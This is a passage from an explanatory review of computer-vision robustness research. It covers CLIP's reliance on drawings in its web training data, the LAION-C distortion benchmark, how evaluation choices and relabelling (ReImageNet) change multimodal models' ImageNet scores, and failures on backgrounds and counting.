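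The random images also included many ambiguous pictures, but the mixture did just as well without them. It contained only images that the classifiers had confidently sorted into photographs or renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control how often each kind of object appeared, so filtering out the drawings may have made some objects rarer. This is unlikely to explain much of the loss, because accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

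Photographs helped a little with renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer added drawings to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) offers weaker support for the same explanation. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on collections that differed more from ImageNet. The paper calls this consistent with domain contamination, but fine-tuning on ImageNet can reduce CLIP's robustness for other reasons.

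### Learning a style from other objects

The results from 2023 and 2024 are compatible because the two experiments removed different images from CLIP's training data. The 2023 experiment removed the web images most like the test sketches but kept at least 12 million other renditions. CLIP could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what drawings look like from drawings of other things. The 2024 experiment removed nearly all the drawings, and CLIP lost most of its advantage on renditions. That advantage therefore depended less on training images that resembled particular test images than on having renditions in the training data at all.

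Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested more directly how far a model can combine objects and styles. They trained small CLIP models on photographs of all the tested classes and varied which drawings they added, while keeping the number of training images similar. All the models then had to recognise the same sketches:

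| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles | 30.1% |
| These and sketches of classes that were wrong answers in the test | 28.1% |
| These and sketches of classes that did not appear in the test | 36.9% |
| These and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the training images included no sketches. Varied training images can therefore help models recognize objects in a style they weren't trained on. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised accuracy by another 14.2 points, so training on the tested style still mattered a good deal.

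The third row seems odd, because extra sketches made the result slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches in training. If the training sketches show cats but no dogs, the model becomes more likely to label any sketched animal a cat. Using sketches of classes outside the test removed this shortcut and raised accuracy to 36.9%.

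Accuracy on very simple doodles stayed poor even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks processed doodles with few of the internal features they used for other images. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels also became more robust when trained on more styles, but CLIP remained more robust than they were. This is some evidence that captions or CLIP's training method improve robustness to new styles beyond the effect of the choice of images.

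None of this directly explains CLIP's success on ObjectNet, which is difficult because it shows objects in unusual poses and rooms. The 2024 filter removed drawings but kept photographs regardless of an object's pose or surroundings. The model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered web images, so drawings do not explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. The advantage could come from web photographs with similarly unusual poses and backgrounds. To test this in the same way, researchers would have to find and remove photographs of overturned chairs, plates in bathrooms and the like from millions of images.

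### LAION-C

ImageNet-C has a similar problem, because noise and blur are already common in web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to restore the novelty with six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with pieces of other photographs that have a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
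- Vertical lines redraws the picture as many short, coloured lines.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five levels, which Li and colleagues tuned so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing at the highest level. They applied the distortions to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set to make 131,040 test images. To make the task manageable for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so guessing would score about 6%.

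The LAION-C study tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images and text. On ImageNet-C, the vision models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% as the damage to the images increased. On LAION-C, it was much lower and fell steeply.

Nineteen students took the same test in a dark room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. These are some of the scores, averaged over the five levels:

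| Viewer | All six | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| CLIP, large transformer, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 68.2% |
| EVA-02, large transformer | 66.8% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% |
| EVA, giant transformer | 67.5% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% |
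| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |

The best model scored 67.5% overall, 12 points more than the "best person". That human score seems to combine several people's results, because each participant was tested on only two of the six distortions, with five blocks of images for each.

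The models' lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, which break up the picture, the best-performing people averaged 64.0%, EVA-02 63.3% and EVA 57.7%. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people did better than every model.

High scores on images with stickers and shapes do not necessarily mean that a model recognised the object. At the highest distortion level, the stickers or shapes covered more than 90% of the object on average. Li and colleagues think that some models used the remaining background, such as a patch of water for a boat. Models and people also made mistakes on largely different images. When GPT-4o was wrong about an image with stickers, it often gave the name of something shown on the stickers.

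### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, which easily found similar pictures. The search shows that blur and noise are familiar, but not that LAION lacks mosaics or glitch effects. Both are known visual styles, and publicly available code inspired the glitch distortion.

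They also point to the lower scores on LAION-C. But even a familiar distortion can be difficult if it destroys information, and people found these images hard too. To check how much information was left, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a very large CLIP-trained transformer on other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. Much of the difficulty therefore came from a lack of training on these distortions. The fine-tuned model may have learned cues that would be useless elsewhere, so its scores do not show how well a generally robust model could do.

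The paper's figures for this model disagree on two distortions. Its summary gives starting scores of 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but its results for the five levels average about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers. This affects the comparison with people, because much of the models' lead came from these two distortions. Without them, EVA-02 averages 70.9% and the best people 63.9%, so the best models are still ahead, but only because of the checkerboard distortion.

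The remaining evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of two image collections. For a single feature, it is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. For example, if the averages are 3 and 5 and the spreads are 1 and 2, the distance is 2² + 1² = 5. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is clearly less typical of the web by this measure. But because the distance compares whole collections, LAION could still contain many thousands of pictures like those in LAION-C without much effect on its average.

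A distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble part of a model's training. The EVA models were trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may have prepared them for covered objects. Models first trained on web images also did not always score higher. A medium-sized transformer trained on the full ImageNet collection with strong augmentation scored 47.1%. A similar transformer with larger patches, first trained on two billion LAION images, scored 36.4%, and a ConvNeXt first trained on the same web images scored 42.3%. These models differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that training methods matter more when the web has few examples of a distortion.

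LAION-C distorts ImageNet photographs, which have typical poses and backgrounds, so it measures tolerance of distortions but not of unusual scenes like those in ObjectNet. Its scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are a poor guide to current systems, which are several generations newer. *Back to Source* (2026) reuses LAION-C's six distortions to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use, which is a different task from recognising the images without adaptation.

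More recent models still have trouble with some altered images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of vision-language models, Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma, under 133 image alterations. The models answered questions about pictures instead of naming objects, so their scores are not comparable with those on LAION-C. How bad an image looked poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Even mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by about 8 points on one of the two question sets, and the largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing or warping the picture.

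## Multimodal language models as image classifiers

Many people now identify things in photographs with multimodal language models such as GPT-5.4, which accept images and text and answer in words. Developers did not design these models to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their ImageNet scores depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question and turn the answer into a class.

### How the model produces a name

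An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, typically one list for each patch of the picture. Additional learned weights convert these lists into the form the language model uses for words, so the model receives the picture and the question as one sequence. It then writes the answer one piece of text at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. If "coffee" has a probability of 0.6 and "mug" then has a probability of 0.9, the probability of "coffee mug" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

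CLIP computes a score for every class name, whereas a language model normally writes a single answer. A researcher can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to all the names, but with 1,000 classes this takes about 1,000 times as long, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026).

Several of these systems use familiar image encoders, such as SigLIP 2 in Qwen3-VL. On the same ImageNet photographs, SigLIP 2 with its own text encoder scored 83.3%, while the best result for Qwen3-VL was 68.7%. The encoder's output therefore probably contains information about the class that the language model does not use when it answers. The comparison is inexact because Qwen's developers trained the combined system further and may have changed the encoder.

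### How the choices change the score

Kisel and colleagues tested five multimodal models on 31,250 validation images from 625 ImageNet classes. They left out most wild animals, which people without special training cannot label reliably. They asked the models for the class in three ways: as a multiple-choice question with four options, as a choice from all 1,000 class names, and as an open-ended question.

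GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the number and difficulty of the options. On a sample of 625 images, it chose the expected answer 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, and 90.7% of the time when they were classes that EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 class names to choose from, its accuracy was 74.7%.

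The first of these scores can be high even when the expected answers are wrong. Human annotators judged the expected answer to be wrong for 88 of the 625 images, including 33 that showed no object from any ImageNet class. GPT-4o failed to choose the expected answer only two or three times on average, so it must have chosen nearly all of the wrong labels, presumably because the other three options were even less plausible. An easy multiple-choice test mostly measures whether a model can rule out unrelated options.

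With the full list, models sometimes answered with a name that was not on it. GPT-4o did so for 5% of the images and LLaVA-OneVision for 27%. In one case, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, for a bird that the annotators had labelled an albatross. Earlier studies had counted all such answers as mistakes. Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to turn the answer and every class name into lists of numbers, then chose the class whose list was most similar to the answer's. They matched free answers to classes in the same way. These are the top-1 scores on ImageNet's original labels:

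| Model | Full list, exact names only | Full list, nearest name | Free answer, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

InternVL3.5 scores almost 21 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision in the first column and almost 3 points lower in the last. The matched scores may be slightly too high, because Kisel and colleagues chose each model's text encoder by how well it worked on the test itself.

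Less obvious evaluation choices also affected accuracy. When LLaVA-OneVision had to answer with a class number instead of a name, its accuracy on the smaller sample fell from 42.6% to 7.7%. GPT-4o received ten photographs per request, and its score rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten came from the same class, because it tended to repeat its answer.

These effects help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yuhui Zhang and collaborators rejected answers outside the list and found multimodal models far less accurate than CLIP. Huan Liu and collaborators mostly used multiple-choice questions and found that newer multimodal models were about as good as CLIP or better.

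### ReImageNet

The score also depends on the labels. Volkov and colleagues, from the same group in Prague, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and called the result ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes and drew boxes around the objects a viewer would notice at once. They found objects from several ImageNet classes in 33.3% of the images and no object from any class in 3.8%.

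About 12% of the images have a wrong original label. Of these, 2,763 have one correct class that differs from the label, 1,387 have several correct classes that do not include the label, and 1,886 have no correct class. For example, one photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

Volkov and colleagues then scored models on the 48,114 images that have at least one correct class, and accepted any correct class as an answer:

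| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.1 |

The multimodal models gained 5 to 6 points, while the networks trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. One reason is that a picture of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a mobile phone. A network trained on ImageNet can learn which of these the label usually names, but a language model may name another object that is just as visible.

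Networks can also learn the labellers' mistakes. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images, but its scores on the new labels imply that at most 42,570 of those matched labels were correct. It must therefore have repeated the original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong, or about a third of them.

Kisel and colleagues attribute much of the apparent weakness of multimodal models to wrong labels and poor test methods. In ReImageNet, the new labels reduced GPT-5.4's deficit to EVA-02 from 18.8 points to 13.7, so wrong labels explain only part of the gap. ReImageNet covers all 1,000 classes, including many similar animal species, and EVA-02 had seen labelled examples of every class.

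The new labels may also favour the multimodal models a little. Annotators could see model predictions as they worked, including those of multimodal models during a later check. In an earlier trial on disputed images, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own about half the time. They could not see the models' names, and many of the changes were surely corrections, but a plausible suggestion can also influence an annotator who is unsure.

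### Small differences and derived tests

Relabelling changed the order of several models. DINOv3 went from 1.6 points ahead of the first version of SigLIP on the original labels to 0.2 behind on the new ones, and EfficientNetV2 went from 0.3 points ahead of the giant SigLIP 2 to 0.8 behind. EVA-02 stayed ahead of the giant SigLIP 2, but its lead shrank from 4.6 points to 2.4. With this many images, chance accounts for only about 0.3 points either way in a single score. A lead of one or two points on the original labels is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises objects better, especially if only one of the models was trained on ImageNet's labels.

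The effect of correcting labels can be larger for classes that are hard to label. When an expert relabelled 159 photographs of the weasel family, GPT-4o's measured accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%. GPT-4o went from nine points behind EVA-02 to four ahead, although a four-point lead could be due to chance with so few images.

Tests derived from ImageNet have wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues used the same method as for ObjectNet, relying on the answers on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed. They estimated that at least 4.4% of the labels were wrong in ImageNetV2, 5.8% in ImageNet-A, 5.6% in ImageNet-Sketch and 1.5% in ImageNet-R. These estimates are open to the same doubt as the one for ObjectNet, especially the estimate for ImageNet-A, which is deliberately difficult.

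Errors of this size cannot explain CLIP's lead of 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch or 74 on ImageNet-A. They matter more for the one or two points of effective robustness that some models trained on extra data had on ImageNetV2. ReImageNet shows that wrong labels affect some kinds of model more than others, so they can distort such comparisons.

ReImageNet also marks drawings, toys and other renditions. Among images with a single correct class, GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points less accurate on renditions than overall, while EfficientNetV2 was 9.8 points less accurate. Volkov and colleagues suggest that training with language helps models generalise to such images. But EfficientNetV2 recognised 79.0% of the renditions and GPT-5.4 recognised 75.6%, and with only 410 renditions, chance could change each score by about four points. The result was clearer for images that require reading, on which Qwen3-VL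 was 15.6 points more accurate than overall and EfficientNetV2 was 6.7 points less accurate.

### Altered images and misleading text

VLM-RobustBench, the 2026 test with 133 image alterations, covered 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. Saxena and colleagues also measured how well nine of these models answered the questions without any picture. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the nine models averaged 88% with the pictures and 41% without. Models can therefore earn part of a high score by guessing likely answers, and the picture adds about 47 points. The most harmful alteration, a strong form of resizing, removed about two-thirds of that gain, while severe darkening lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

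Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models depend strongly on the usual orientation. However, they kept the questions and expected answers the same, even though these alterations change the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car or which object is on top. Some of the "errors" may therefore be accurate descriptions of the altered image.

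Fine distortions also affect image encoders used without a language model. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied nine common alterations to ImageNet photographs. Frosted-glass blur reduced the accuracy of a large CLIP model from 68.4% to 59.0%, while changes in contrast reduced it by only 1.1 points. The same blur reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, with a classifier trained on ImageNet, from 86.6% to 82.9%. CLIP and DINOv2 date from 2021 and 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest encoders. But the similar pattern suggests that at least some of the multimodal models' difficulty with blur comes from the image encoder.

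Another 2026 audit, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on more natural kinds of variation. The models came from several families, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2, a 2023 system that connects an image encoder to a language model. The test images included ImageNet-A and photographs of objects with a written label, such as a sticker, naming something else. CLIP's attention often moved from the object to the writing. Versions of CLIP trained to resist tiny adversarial changes did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, scoring 31.6% on the mislabelled objects and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall.

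CLIP did particularly badly on computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, scoring 38.3%. A search program had repeatedly modified the descriptions used to generate them, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", to produce images that a classifier got wrong, so the set, like ImageNet-A, exaggerates how often a model would fail on unselected images. The audit also tested mostly image encoders with simple additions for each task, not the complete systems that people use as assistants.

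### Animals against unusual backgrounds

ObjectNet varied backgrounds together with pose and viewpoint. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) focused on backgrounds in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs of animals in common and less common surroundings. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. CLIP models with different encoders and training data showed similar drops in accuracy, while the backgrounds had little effect on networks trained on ImageNet.

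Wang and colleagues argue that most earlier tests may make CLIP look too robust because those tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Their own test, CounterAnimal, may have the opposite bias because they tailored it to CLIP. They also found that CLIP was more robust with larger models and better training data.

The two groups of photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the backgrounds with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal, the gap between the groups remained.

 

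*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced only a small fraction of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to the background and attributed part of the gap to harder images in one group. The 27-point difference for polar bears is therefore an upper estimate of the background's effect.

ReImageNet's boxes can also be used to remove an object's surroundings. When Volkov and colleagues cut out every labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the cut-outs, while Gemma 4's fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Lost detail probably explains some of both drops, because the cut-outs include many small objects that were not the main subject. Still, EVA-02's 16-point lead on whole images disappeared on the cut-outs.

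Multimodal models can also rely on misleading surroundings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and added ten artificial examples of each. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of association absent from the training examples, so training can correct much of this weakness. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the choice of questions made low scores likely.

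### Recognising, counting and locating

A model can recognise an object and still answer a question about the picture incorrectly. If a photograph shows three red mugs on a shelf, "bowls" is a recognition error, but "four red mugs" is a counting error and "three red mugs under the shelf" is a location error. Tests that mix questions about recognition, counting and location, including MMBench, do not measure object recognition alone.

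*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) sorted the mistakes of two small models in roughly this way. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common mistake was to identify the right kind of object but describe it wrongly, for example by giving the wrong colour or action. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o sorted the mistakes from the text of the questions and answers, without access to the pictures.

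Newer models still have trouble with counting. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that students found easy but that leading models of October 2025 had answered wrongly. By July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66.9% of the questions about images correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 58.7%. No model exceeded 60% on counting objects in images. Only about 43 of the 235 questions involved interpreting an image, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. The scores also don't measure how often these models miscount in ordinary use, since every question was chosen because earlier models had answered it wrongly.
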